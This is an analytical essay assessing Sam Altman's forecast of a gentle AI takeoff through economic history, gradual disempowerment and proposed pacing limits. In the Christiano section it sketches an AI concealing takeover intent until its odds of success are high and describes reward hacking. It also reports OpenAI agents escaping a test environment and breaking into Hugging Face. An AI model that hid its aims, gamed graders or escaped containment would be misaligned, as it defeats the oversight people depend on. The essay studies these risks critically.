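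Lawmakers usually need years to act. At its 2025 pace, METR's time horizon grows roughly fortyfold between one US congressional election and the next, even on a perfectly smooth exponential. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, compares AI to the hobbits in *The Lord of the Rings* and political institutions to Treebeard, a walking tree who needs a full day to say hello to another tree. Altman similarly said in December that the central difficulty was that machines develop on machine time while people still live on human time.

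### British wages after 1780

Altman supports his optimism with history, writing that people will find new things to do and want, and that "job change after the industrial revolution is a good recent example". Over the long run he is right. The share of American workers in farming fell from about 41% in 1900 to about 2% in 2000, and this did not leave 39% of workers permanently unemployed.

The first generations to live through industrialisation did much worse than later ones. In *Engels' Pause* (2009), the economic historian Robert Allen estimated that output per worker in Britain rose by 46% between 1780 and 1840, while real wages rose by only 12%. Most of the gains went to owners of capital. Wages caught up between 1840 and 1900, rising by 123% while output per worker rose by 90%, but by then anyone who had started work in 1780 would have been dead or very old.

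Historians dispute these figures. Gregory Clark's wage series shows workers gaining earlier, while Charles Feinstein found that the average working-class family's standard of living improved by less than 15% between the 1780s and the 1850s. War with France and a fast-growing population also held wages down, so machines were not the only cause. But the technological change was very gradual, with output per worker growing by only about 0.6% a year on Allen's numbers, and it still left many people behind for decades.

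A slow decline can prolong the damage. Britain had about 240,000 hand-loom cotton weavers in 1830 and about 43,000 in 1850. Their pay had collapsed well before most of the jobs disappeared, yet new workers kept entering the trade because it was easy to learn. An overnight collapse would have been harder on existing weavers, but fewer people would have entered the trade.

In Allen's explanation of the recovery, new machinery raised profits, owners reinvested them, and once they had built up enough capital, they needed workers to use it and had to pay them more. Politics also helped, though slowly. Richard Arkwright opened his water-powered cotton mill at Cromford in 1771, and Parliament did not send inspectors into factories until 1833. Workers could press for such changes because employers needed their labour and governments could not ignore them forever. If new capital consists of AI and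 robots that do the work themselves, more investment might not raise demand for workers, and strikes would lose much of their force.

By December 2026 Altman had changed his comparison, saying that if all goes well, the experience will be closer to the Renaissance than to the industrial revolution, because repetitive factory shifts may have made people feel less human. He also expects AI to make goods so much cheaper that measured GDP could fall while life gets better. The Renaissance is a more attractive example, but it was not gentle. Printing helped spread the Reformation, and more than a century of religious wars followed.

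### Competitors that are better at everything

Mowshowitz rejects the appeal to history altogether. Displaced farm workers found other jobs because there was plenty of work that tractors couldn't do. If AI becomes better at everything, he argues, it will do the new jobs too, except those that are only valuable when a person does them. People also can't adapt to something that kills them or takes away the resources they need to live.

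Mowshowitz uses chess as an example. After machines began beating people, a person and a machine together could still beat a machine alone for a while, but eventually the person no longer added anything. He thinks medical diagnosis is going the same way, and that a doctor who overrules the AI may already do more harm than good. If he is right, Altman's "merge" of people and machines is a temporary stage before people become unnecessary.

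Economists' standard reply is that trade depends on comparative advantage. A lawyer who types faster than any secretary still hires one to free up time for legal work. Likewise, AI systems that outperform people at everything would leave some work to people as long as computing power was scarce. But comparative advantage doesn't guarantee that this work would pay well. If an AI system can do an hour of someone's job for 50 cents, few employers will pay a person more than that. That limit would be very low if the cost of intelligence fell as Altman expects.

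Low wages might not matter if everything else became cheap too, or if people had other income. But land would probably stay expensive, and a person earning 50 cents an hour would still have to rent some. The argument that people will adapt therefore depends on who owns the machines and what governments choose to redistribute. Altman's essay proposes no policies. The writer Matthew Yglesias asked him to suggest some, and Mowshowitz excused the omission on the grounds that any concrete proposal would require painful trade-offs, and anyone who names them before they are unavoidable gets attacked.

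### "Solve alignment", then share it out

Altman's plan for a good outcome is to solve alignment first, and then make superintelligence cheap, widely available and not too concentrated in any person, company or country. Mowshowitz objects that Altman names the alignment problem without saying how to solve it, or even that it might be hard. A short essay can fairly state a goal without describing the research, but Altman's claim that living through the change will "probably" be manageable assumes that someone will probably solve alignment.

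Altman's readers disagreed about his example of misaligned AI. He cites social media feeds, because they exploit people's short-term impulses against their long-term wishes. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project worried that this gives the wrong impression, since he is most concerned that nobody will be able to give a superintelligence any chosen goal. Jeffrey Ladish, another AI safety researcher, thought Altman was aiming for the right thing but was far too optimistic about achieving it. Mowshowitz adds that the feeds are already aligned, in a sense, to the companies that run them. Engineers know how to make a feed serve its users better, but companies don't do it because it would earn them less.

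The two steps also conflict. In the first, AI acts on what people "collectively" want, while in the second, individual users get a lot of freedom. When a user wants something that most people don't, the AI cannot satisfy both. Altman leaves it to society to decide the "broad bounds" of users' freedom, and says the sooner that conversation starts, the better. Mowshowitz complains that Altman avoids starting it himself. He also asks why anyone with a superintelligence would voluntarily share it, and how sharing it with every country fits with the talk that America must win the race.

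OpenAI has since said more about the second step. In *Our principles*, Altman (2026) states that a good outcome "is not guaranteed" and presents the distribution of power as a choice people still have to make. OpenAI's *Built for broad benefit* argues that the future is safer if power is widely distributed, because more people can then help build defences. This argument depends on defence keeping up with attack. If a billion people have access and one in ten million wants to cause mass deaths, defenders have to stop all hundred of them.

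### Losing influence a little at a time

*Gradual Disempowerment*, a January 2025 paper by Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues, argues that the outcome could also be bad without an attack, a rebellion by AI systems or a sudden jump in progress. In their view, the economy, culture and the state serve people's interests partly because these systems cannot run without people. As AI replaces human work in each system, people lose influence over it.

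People influence what companies produce through the wages they earn and spend and the decisions they make at work. As AI does more of the work, a smaller share of income goes to wages, so what people want matters less to producers. Companies that keep people in charge of decisions will also tend to lose to companies that let faster, cheaper AI decide. More of what the economy produces could then serve other companies and their machines.

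Culture has depended on people to create ideas and pass them on, so an ideology that ruined everyone who believed it would eventually run out of believers. AI systems can write stories, recommend them, summarise them for other AI systems and keep lonely people company, so ideas could spread without doing their human audience any good. Ideas could also change much faster than people can learn which ones are harmful.

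States need people as taxpayers, soldiers and officials, which gives citizens influence over their rulers beyond voting. A government that drew its revenue from AI companies and its security from automated police and armies could ignore its citizens. Kulveit and colleagues compare such governments to those of some oil-rich countries, whose rulers can rely on oil revenue and need their citizens' cooperation less.

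People normally use one of these systems to repair another, as when voters regulate companies or strikers win changes in the law. Kulveit and colleagues argue that this protection can fail when people's influence weakens in every system at once, because companies can turn wealth into political power, and a culture shaped by AI can make the handover seem natural. Each step may look sensible to the person who takes it, such as a manager who gives a job to an AI because it does the work better, or a minister who follows an AI's advice because it is better. If people handed over 5% of their remaining decisions every year, they would still make about half of their original decisions after 14 years but only a tenth after 45.

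One reply is that an AI that does what its users want would protect them, since it could warn them that they were losing influence and tell them how to regain it. But a shopkeeper whose AI gives an accurate warning will still lose customers to competitors who automate. Good advice to individuals doesn't solve a collective action problem, though AI might also help people negotiate and enforce an agreement.

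Another reply is that people can keep their influence through ownership. Pensioners live on investments without working, and Norway has used its oil wealth to build up a public fund while staying a democracy. But Norway was already a stable democracy when it found oil in 1969, so its citizens could decide what to do with the money. The example supports setting up shared ownership before governments stop depending on people's work, but gives little reason to think that doing so afterwards would succeed.

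A more basic objection is that losing influence isn't always harmful. Most people have little say over the economy today, and many live well. Children have almost no say, but they do well because adults with influence care about them. The objection therefore assumes that the AI systems or their owners would care about everyone else.

These replies show that gradual disempowerment is avoidable, which its proponents accept, but not that moving slowly is enough to avoid it. The effects on employment measured so far are small and give little evidence that it has begun. Altman expressed a similar worry in December 2026, when he said the AI industry had long implied that people should trade their freedom and agency for material wealth. He said this sounded like an invitation to become a "happy pet", and called it the wrong direction as well as bad communication.

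### Christiano's warning

A gradual takeoff can also end in a sudden loss of control. Paul Christiano, the leading gradualist, always used "slow" to describe a takeoff much faster than ordinary growth, and he never thought a slow takeoff was necessarily safe. In *What failure looks like* (2019), he described a world that keeps improving by every measure people use while drifting away from what they care about. Automated systems could then fail together, faster than people could recover. According to Forbes Australia, he told the audience at the Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November 2026 that he sees "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years".

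Christiano worries that training can teach a model to pursue high scores rather than good work. Companies reward a model when its work scores well, and a grader who can't tell good work from work that only looks good rewards both. The model gets more opportunities to exploit this as tasks become harder for people to check. All of this can happen gradually, including the decline in people's ability to notice it.

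A model's behaviour could still change abruptly. Suppose an AI system would gain 1 unit of whatever it values from a successful takeover and lose 9 from a failed one. It would do better to cooperate until its chance of success passed 90%. That chance might rise smoothly from 10% to 89% over several years while the system behaved perfectly well, so people would have no failure to learn from until it was too late. But a less patient or less careful system would try too early and get caught, which might give people a warning. OpenAI's models broke out of a test in July 2026, when they were still easy to shut down.

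Christiano gave no number for "high". His forecast matters here mainly because he agrees with most of what Altman believes about how AI will progress, but draws nearly the opposite conclusion about how safe people are.

### A speed limit and a ceiling

Anthropic and OpenAI both proposed restraint on 30 November 2026, the fourth anniversary of ChatGPT's release. In Anthropic's proposal, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) wrote that stopping AI development was "both infeasible and undesirable", but that companies had to slow down enough to get through the most dangerous stretch safely. He had already argued in his September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer and that progress would "still seem fast" after a slowdown.

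Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to allow time to improve the model's alignment and protect its weights from theft. According to the passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), no incident had prompted the delay. Amodei considered six weeks very substantial because American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. One reader asked how outsiders could know that Anthropic hadn't simply finished one round of pretraining and moved its computers to the next stage of work, as it might have done anyway. Another replied that an employee would probably expose such a public deception.

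Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it for research on improving later models. During that time, people can study the new model. Amodei wants the law to require a longer wait, of perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, and to let a qualified agency extend it. His other proposals for legislation are:

- Companies would assess the risks each time they start to train a frontier model or use one internally, and would publicly disclose serious incidents.
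- Government agencies, or organisations they license, would test the models.
- Independent evaluators would work inside the companies with roughly the access of an employee.
- The government could block the training or use of models that cross capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety and security.

The waiting period directly limits the speed of the research loop by setting a minimum time between generations. As Ord showed, any such minimum prevents growth from reaching infinity at a finite date, but growth can still be fast. Suppose each generation improves AI software by 20% and only the wait takes time. With a 14-day wait, 26 generations fit into a year and software improves more than a hundredfold. A 60-day wait reduces that to about threefold, and a 90-day wait to about twofold. In reality, training takes time too, and companies could keep using their older models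 for research during the wait.

Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, used the AI Futures Project's model to estimate how much waiting periods would slow AI development. If companies kept up a 14-day wait throughout takeoff, full automation of AI research would arrive about two weeks later. A wait of 60 to 90 days would delay it by about two months, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. Anthropic's six-week postponement of one training run gains only two or three days because the rest of its research continues, though Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates this effect. All these figures are medians of wide ranges. Lifland welcomes the waiting period, but thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown and therefore an agreement with China.

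Amodei writes that the right choices can make AI's risks "very small". Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that Amodei asserts this without arguing for it. Mowshowitz grants that careful operation solves most of the safety problems of today's systems. The whole strategy depends on whether it would be enough for a superintelligence.

In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and Brockman called for limits on how smart a superintelligence can be relative to people. The limits could rise as safety methods improve and people become more capable, but a company would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each threshold. They wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender humanity's control over its future. OpenAI had paused the training and testing of its most capable models in September,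 after an agent escaped from its test environment, and the post says the pause came "at a real competitive cost".

Their reason is that even a perfectly aligned AI may be beyond our control if it is vastly beyond our understanding (quoted in Reece 2026, *Today's AI safety posts*). This contradicts the June 2025 plan, which was to solve alignment and then give everyone cheap superintelligence. By November 2026, Altman thought people would need a ceiling on its intelligence even after solving alignment.

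Setting a ceiling requires a measure, and OpenAI suggests perplexity, which its chief scientist proposed a week earlier in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. If a model assigns probabilities of one half and one eighth to the next two words in a text, the geometric mean of those probabilities is one quarter, and the perplexity is the inverse, 4. A perfect predictor would score 1. Perplexity takes little computation to calculate, and companies can compare it over time as long as they all use the same text and count it in the same units.

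Perplexity is a strange way to measure how far AI exceeds people, though. Researchers including Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research found in 2022 that people were worse at predicting the next word than even small language models, which were clearly less intelligent than people in most other ways. The score also describes only one model, while Altman said in December that swarms of cooperating agents are a new way to scale AI. Ten thousand copies of a model that stays within the limit might together do what the limit was meant to prevent.

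Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, points out that the post doesn't say where the first limit should be, who would check that companies respect it, or what would happen to a company that didn't. The education technologist Stephen Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, called the post a fancy way of saying there are no limits. That is too dismissive of a first proposal, but the post would have prevented nothing on the day it appeared.

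### From forecast to rule

A week later, on 6 December, Altman explained his reasons more directly. He called himself a natural accelerationist who had, with regret, come to support a cap. According to Stanciuc, he said he was not highly confident that full recursive self-improvement would go well for people. The Express Tribune's *OpenAI CEO says humanity on 'eve of singularity'* (2026) reports that AI's rapid gains in mathematical ability had changed his mind about self-improving systems. He was already discussing limits with other laboratories and was fairly optimistic that they would agree.

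The 2025 essay gave the "larval" loop, in which AI helps build better AI, as one of the reasons to expect wonders, and it described progress as staying smooth without intervention. Altman now expects the mature form of that loop to be dangerous unless companies restrain it together. A gentle takeoff has therefore become, at least in part, something people have to enforce. Altman could reply that his forecast always assumed people would act sensibly. But the essay never mentioned this kind of restraint, and a forecast that depends on it is only as good as the reasons to expect it.

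Those reasons are still weak. Each company falls behind if it slows down alone, and Horowitz told Altman that OpenAI, Anthropic and every other lab in the world would have to act together. In September, Dave Karpf (2026) asked in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* whether the industry should be allowed to police itself, and noted that Amodei was calling for a slowdown while his company was ahead. A leading company may be sincere and still benefit from rules that keep its rivals behind. That is a reason to have someone other than the companies set the limits and check that they are followed, which Amodei's legislation would do and OpenAI's post leaves open.

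Enforcement would also address only some of the dangers. A speed limit gives people more time to find and correct failures, and a ceiling on capability might keep AI within what they can understand. Neither would do much to protect wages or prevent gradual disempowerment. An AI system no smarter than a good accountant would comply with any limit on superintelligence, but it could still take the accountant's job if it cost a hundredth as much.

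## Is the essay a forecast or a reassurance?

By late 2026 Altman was asking for limits on AI that his 2025 essay never mentions. Some critics think he left them out because he wasn't mainly trying to predict the future. Some of them say he wanted to calm the public and keep regulators away, others that he inflated what OpenAI had achieved, and others that he ignored the costs. Each accusation needs its own evidence, and a reader can accept one without accepting the others.

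### Calming an anxious public

James Pethokoukis, who writes the pro-growth newsletter Faster, Please!, took the essay as a serious piece "meant to inform and also persuade". He thinks the persuasion begins with the title. He calls the essay a "strategically-timed counternarrative" to two pieces of bad news for the industry. Amodei had just warned that AI could push unemployment to 20%, and a Pew poll had found that only 17% of Americans viewed AI positively, compared with 56% of experts. Altman writes that people will find new things to do and that a richer world can afford new policies, which can be read as a reply to Amodei. Pethokoukis argues that by making superintelligence seem inevitable but gradual, Altman makes radical change easier to accept, until "resistance dissolves".

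Pethokoukis leans towards the thesis himself, because important technologies have usually taken a long time to raise productivity. He infers Altman's purpose from the timing alone, writing that he "would guess" Altman knew about the poll. But Altman may also have announced that superintelligence is close to support a product launch, since OpenAI released a new model, o3-pro, and cut the price of o3 by 80% on the day the essay appeared.

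Mowshowitz goes further and finds it hard not to read the closing wish, that humanity might scale "uneventfully" through superintelligence, as "don't worry, nothing to see here" and "so don't regulate me". US lawmakers were debating AI regulation at the time. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years. The same month, Altman told a Senate committee that requiring government approval before companies release powerful AI would be "disastrous". Two years earlier, testifying alongside Marcus at a Senate hearing, he had proposed an agency to license such systems.

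Altman opposed strict regulation when he wrote the essay, but that doesn't show that this was why he wrote it. He never mentions regulation in it, though he does say that abundance depends on "good governance" and that society has to set bounds on what users may do with AI. He also closes with a wish, which suggests he wasn't certain it would come true.

Mowshowitz quotes a milder explanation from Daniel Faggella, who expects the singularity not to be gentle. Faggella doesn't blame Altman, because "the incentives make it hard to say otherwise". On this account, Altman may not be trying to mislead anyone. Most people in his position would write something similar, so the essay is weak evidence that the future will be gentle, even if he believes it.

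### "Did Elizabeth Holmes do the same?"

Marcus made nearly the opposite accusation within hours of the essay's publication. Wilkins recounts in *Sam Altman Goes Off at AI Skeptic* that Marcus wrote that Altman kept making "bigger and bigger promises that are harder to keep", and asked whether Elizabeth Holmes had done the same. He added a picture of Altman's head on a portrait of Holmes, whose blood-testing company Theranos collapsed after investigators found that its leaders had deceived investors about what its technology could do.

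Altman replied that he couldn't tell whether Marcus was "a troll or just extremely intellectually dishonest". He cited hundreds of millions of happy users, the fifth-biggest website in the world, and people who called ChatGPT the biggest change ever to their productivity. Marcus answered that he would praise OpenAI if not for the hype, which he said had "massively overstated" what the technology could do then and in the near future.

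The comparison with Theranos is unfair in one respect. Patients and investors couldn't easily check whether a Theranos blood test was accurate, whereas anyone can open ChatGPT and see what it gets wrong. But Altman's reply about how many people use ChatGPT doesn't answer the accusation, because people can find a chatbot useful even if its maker isn't close to building superintelligence.

Marcus's charge seems more accurate about June 2025 than about the months that followed. Altman probably overstated what had already happened, since he announced a takeoff before anyone had good evidence that AI was speeding up AI research. However, the discoveries he predicted for 2026 arrived on time, and some of his critics made much less accurate forecasts. For example, Creative Collaboration's *Sam Altman's wild essay on 'Singularity' sums up AI hype* (2025) denied that there had been any advances in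 reasoning. The following year, Landymore reports, an AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous problems in mathematics, threw the field into disarray.

Altman's promises have kept growing, as Marcus said they would. According to Stanciuc, Altman suggested in December 2026 that, with enough computing power, the next models might make space elevators or nanobots possible. A bigger promise is inflated only if it exceeds what the technology can do, and nobody can yet check whether this one does.

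### Costs in subordinate clauses

In Ars Technica's *What the heck is wrong with our AI overlords?* (2026), Nate Anderson sums up the thesis of Altman's essay, which he notes nearly 600,000 people had read, as "AI is all upside". He mocks the rest of the essay for dismissing any real downsides because people get used to things. Many of Altman's statements seem to him more like pitches than attempts to think about the future.

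Anderson's summary is wrong if taken literally. Altman mentions lost jobs and concentrated power, and writes that a small misalignment across hundreds of millions of users can do a great deal of harm.

Anderson is closer to the truth about how Altman handles these dangers, because Altman usually follows a danger with a benefit in the same sentence. Jobs will disappear, "but on the other hand" the world will be getting much richer. People will make plenty of mistakes, but they will "learn and adapt quickly". People need to solve the safety issues, "but then" it is critically important to distribute superintelligence widely. The remark about misalignment is an exception, since it starts with the benefit and ends with the harm.

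Altman's figures for ChatGPT's energy use are a more concrete example. He compares the 0.34 watt-hours of an average query to running an oven for a little over a second. Creative Collaboration's article objects that he doesn't specify the model and leaves out the energy needed for training, which worries researchers more. The figure is plausible, since Mowshowitz notes that Epoch AI had independently estimated 0.3 watt-hours. But the energy per query can look trivial even when the total is large. OpenAI said in July 2025 that ChatGPT received about 2.5 billion prompts a day. At 0.34 watt-hours each, that is roughly 310 gigawatt-hours a year, about as much electricity as 30,000 American homes use.

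### How one essay can inflate and calm

Marcus's and Mowshowitz's criticisms have opposite implications for whether Altman's reassurance is justified. If AI is much weaker than Altman says, people have less reason to fear it, and some reassurance is justified. If it is as powerful as he says, he needs a much better argument for staying calm. A critic can still consistently make both criticisms by arguing that Altman overstated what AI could do in 2025 and understated how dangerous later systems will be.

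Zeff (2025), in *Sam Altman thinks AI will have 'novel insights' next year*, described the essay as typical of Altman, who hypes the promise of AGI "while simultaneously downplaying its arrival". Altman can do both because he makes separate claims about how powerful the technology will become and how it will feel to live with. Investors and engineers care most about its power. OpenAI announced in March 2025 that it would raise up to $40 billion, and investors are unlikely to provide that much for a modest improvement in office software. Voters and lawmakers have more reason to ask how the technology will affect them.

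Calling the change gentle can also help Altman defend the claim that it has begun. Readers may reasonably ask why so little looks different if takeoff has started, and he can answer that the takeoff is gentle. TechRadar's *We are past the event horizon* suggests that his stress on a gentle curve could be "an attempt to explain why we haven't achieved AGI quite yet". The explanation may be correct, since slow adoption kept daily life normal for most people, but it would be just as useful to him if no takeoff had begun.

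### What the wording shows

The passage on "serious challenges" takes up about 225 of the essay's roughly 1,740 words, or 13%. Adding the sentence about lost jobs and the remark about misalignment brings the share to about 15%. Only about 60 of those 225 words describe anything going wrong, and 43 of the 60 are about social media feeds. The essay never uses the words "risk", "extinction" or "regulation".

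Such counts are a crude measure, because a writer can give a serious warning in one sentence. But they suggest that Altman wasn't trying to weigh benefits against dangers, since most of the essay describes progress and what people could gain from it.

Altman states without qualification that takeoff has started and that intelligence and energy will become "wildly abundant", but he hedges when he says the change will be mild. He says only that the 2030s "may" not be wildly different in the most important ways. Three of his five uses of "probably" also qualify claims of mild change: that experts will stay ahead of novices, that society won't replace its social contract all at once, and that living through the change will feel manageable.

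Altman makes some comforting claims without hedging, including that society is resilient and that "we'll all get better stuff". But he is less confident about the central question of what the singularity will be like to live through than about its arrival. His wording therefore better supports the charge that he exaggerates AI's power than the charge that he is offering reassurance. Hurried readers may still come away reassured if they remember only the word "gentle".

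Creative Collaboration's article argues that Altman's predictions rely too heavily on "likely", "may" and "maybe". This objection is weak for the dated predictions, because a careful forecaster should be less sure about 2027 than about 2026, and Altman does hedge more for the later year. Percentages would have made his predictions easier to check.

Altman promises very little when he writes that people in the 2030s "will" still love their families and swim in lakes. Mowshowitz says this essentially asserts that they will be alive. That is still a substantial claim from Altman, who once doubted that humanity would survive superintelligence, and he offers no argument for it. He is also more certain here than in the sentence before, where he says only that the decade "may" not be wildly different.

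### The same author in 2015 and 2023

In *Machine intelligence, part 1*, a 2015 post on the same personal blog, Altman called superhuman machine intelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". He argued that a machine might wipe people out without hating them, while pursuing some other goal, much as people wash bacteria off their hands. He also wrote that humanity's survival "may not be possible".

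In his 2015 post, Altman wrote that progress might look slow and then "all of a sudden go vertical", with things getting out of control very quickly. He added in brackets that it might be more gradual and "we may barely perceive it happening". Ten years later, gradual change had become his main forecast, and he said the curve only looks steep from a distance.

The second part, reprinted in *Sam Altman's 2015 blog posts Machine Intelligence*, calls on all governments to regulate the technology. Altman wanted regulators to monitor the companies developing it. He suggested that past a certain point, developers might have to work on computers cut off from any network and have a person approve each round of self-improvement. He granted that superhuman machines could solve many of humanity's problems, but thought this was "not the default case". He thanked several people for reading drafts, "especially"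 Amodei, whose warnings about jobs he later seemed to answer.

Altman was still warning of existential risk in 2023. In OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence*, he, Brockman and Sutskever wrote that, given the possibility of such risk, "we can't just be reactive". They proposed an international authority, modelled on the one for nuclear energy, that could inspect the most powerful AI projects and restrict their use. They also promised astonishing economic growth. The Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* came out eight days later with Altman among its signatories. It is a single sentence that places the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war as a global priority.

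One possible explanation for the change in tone is that Altman changed his mind, since chatbots trained on human writing turned out to be easier to direct than the single-minded optimisers he described in 2015. But he doesn't say so in the essay or cite any evidence that the danger has shrunk.

Altman may also have been correcting whichever mistake seemed most common at the time. In 2015 he complained that many people thought dangerous AI would never come or was very far off, while by 2025 polls showed that the public was worried. This explains the contrast with 2015 better than the contrast with 2023, when ChatGPT was already famous and he still signed a warning about extinction. But the politics had changed since 2023. In January 2025 the new US administration revoked its predecessor's main executive order on AI safety, and talk of extinction may have won Altman less support in Washington.

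Business interests are another possible explanation, but Altman also had them when he was raising the alarm. At a conference in 2015 he said that AI would probably lead to the end of the world, "but in the meantime, there'll be great companies". *Sam Altman Investing in 'AI Safety Research'* (Galef, 2015) reports the remark and his statement that he had recently invested in a company doing AI safety research. He helped found OpenAI that December, and a warning that the wrong people might build superintelligence first can help a new laboratory recruit.

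### What his motives would prove

An author's interest in a claim affects how far readers should trust statements they can't check, though it doesn't make the claim false. Suppose Altman would have published a calming essay with 90% probability if OpenAI's private evidence supported a gentle takeoff, and with 80% probability if it didn't. Seeing the essay should then multiply a reader's odds of a gentle takeoff by only 1.125. This matters for a statement such as "most of the path in front of us is now lit", because readers have to rely on his view from inside the company. It matters much less for his comparison with the industrial revolution, because readers can check what happened to British wages.

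The essay's first sentence also makes it less likely that Altman only wanted to soothe people, since a publicist with that aim would hardly begin by announcing that humanity has passed a point of no return. One of Pethokoukis's readers responded that people feel more anger than anxiety about AI, and that its developers underestimate the "boiling rage" building around it.

Alarm about AI can also help a company. Slashdot's *Are Warnings of Superintelligence 'Inevitability' Masking a Grab for Power?* quotes O'Sullivan, who writes that once people accept AGI as inevitable, they "stop asking whether it should be built". He thinks Altman wants to cast OpenAI as humanity's champion. After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, some people even called the break-in a marketing stunt, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez. Altman called the technology "hugely positive" days later.

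Each of these suspicions may be reasonable, but if both calm and alarm count as marketing, nothing Altman writes could count as evidence against them. Critics have likewise complained that nothing could count against his claim about the singularity. Actions that require a sacrifice are better evidence than words. OpenAI's pause in testing its most capable models in September 2026 is some evidence that his later worry is sincere, though it doesn't show what he was thinking fifteen months earlier.

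There is little direct evidence of why Altman wrote the essay. None of these critics cites a draft, an internal message or a colleague's account. They rely on the essay's timing, Altman's position and his changes of tone. These show that he had reasons to reassure people and to impress them, but not which reasons motivated him.

Only the "don't regulate me" criticism depends on Altman's motives. If an economist with no stake in AI had published the same essay, Marcus could still object that it overstates the progress made by 2025, Anderson that it passes too quickly over the costs, and Mowshowitz that "solve the alignment problem" is a goal without a method.
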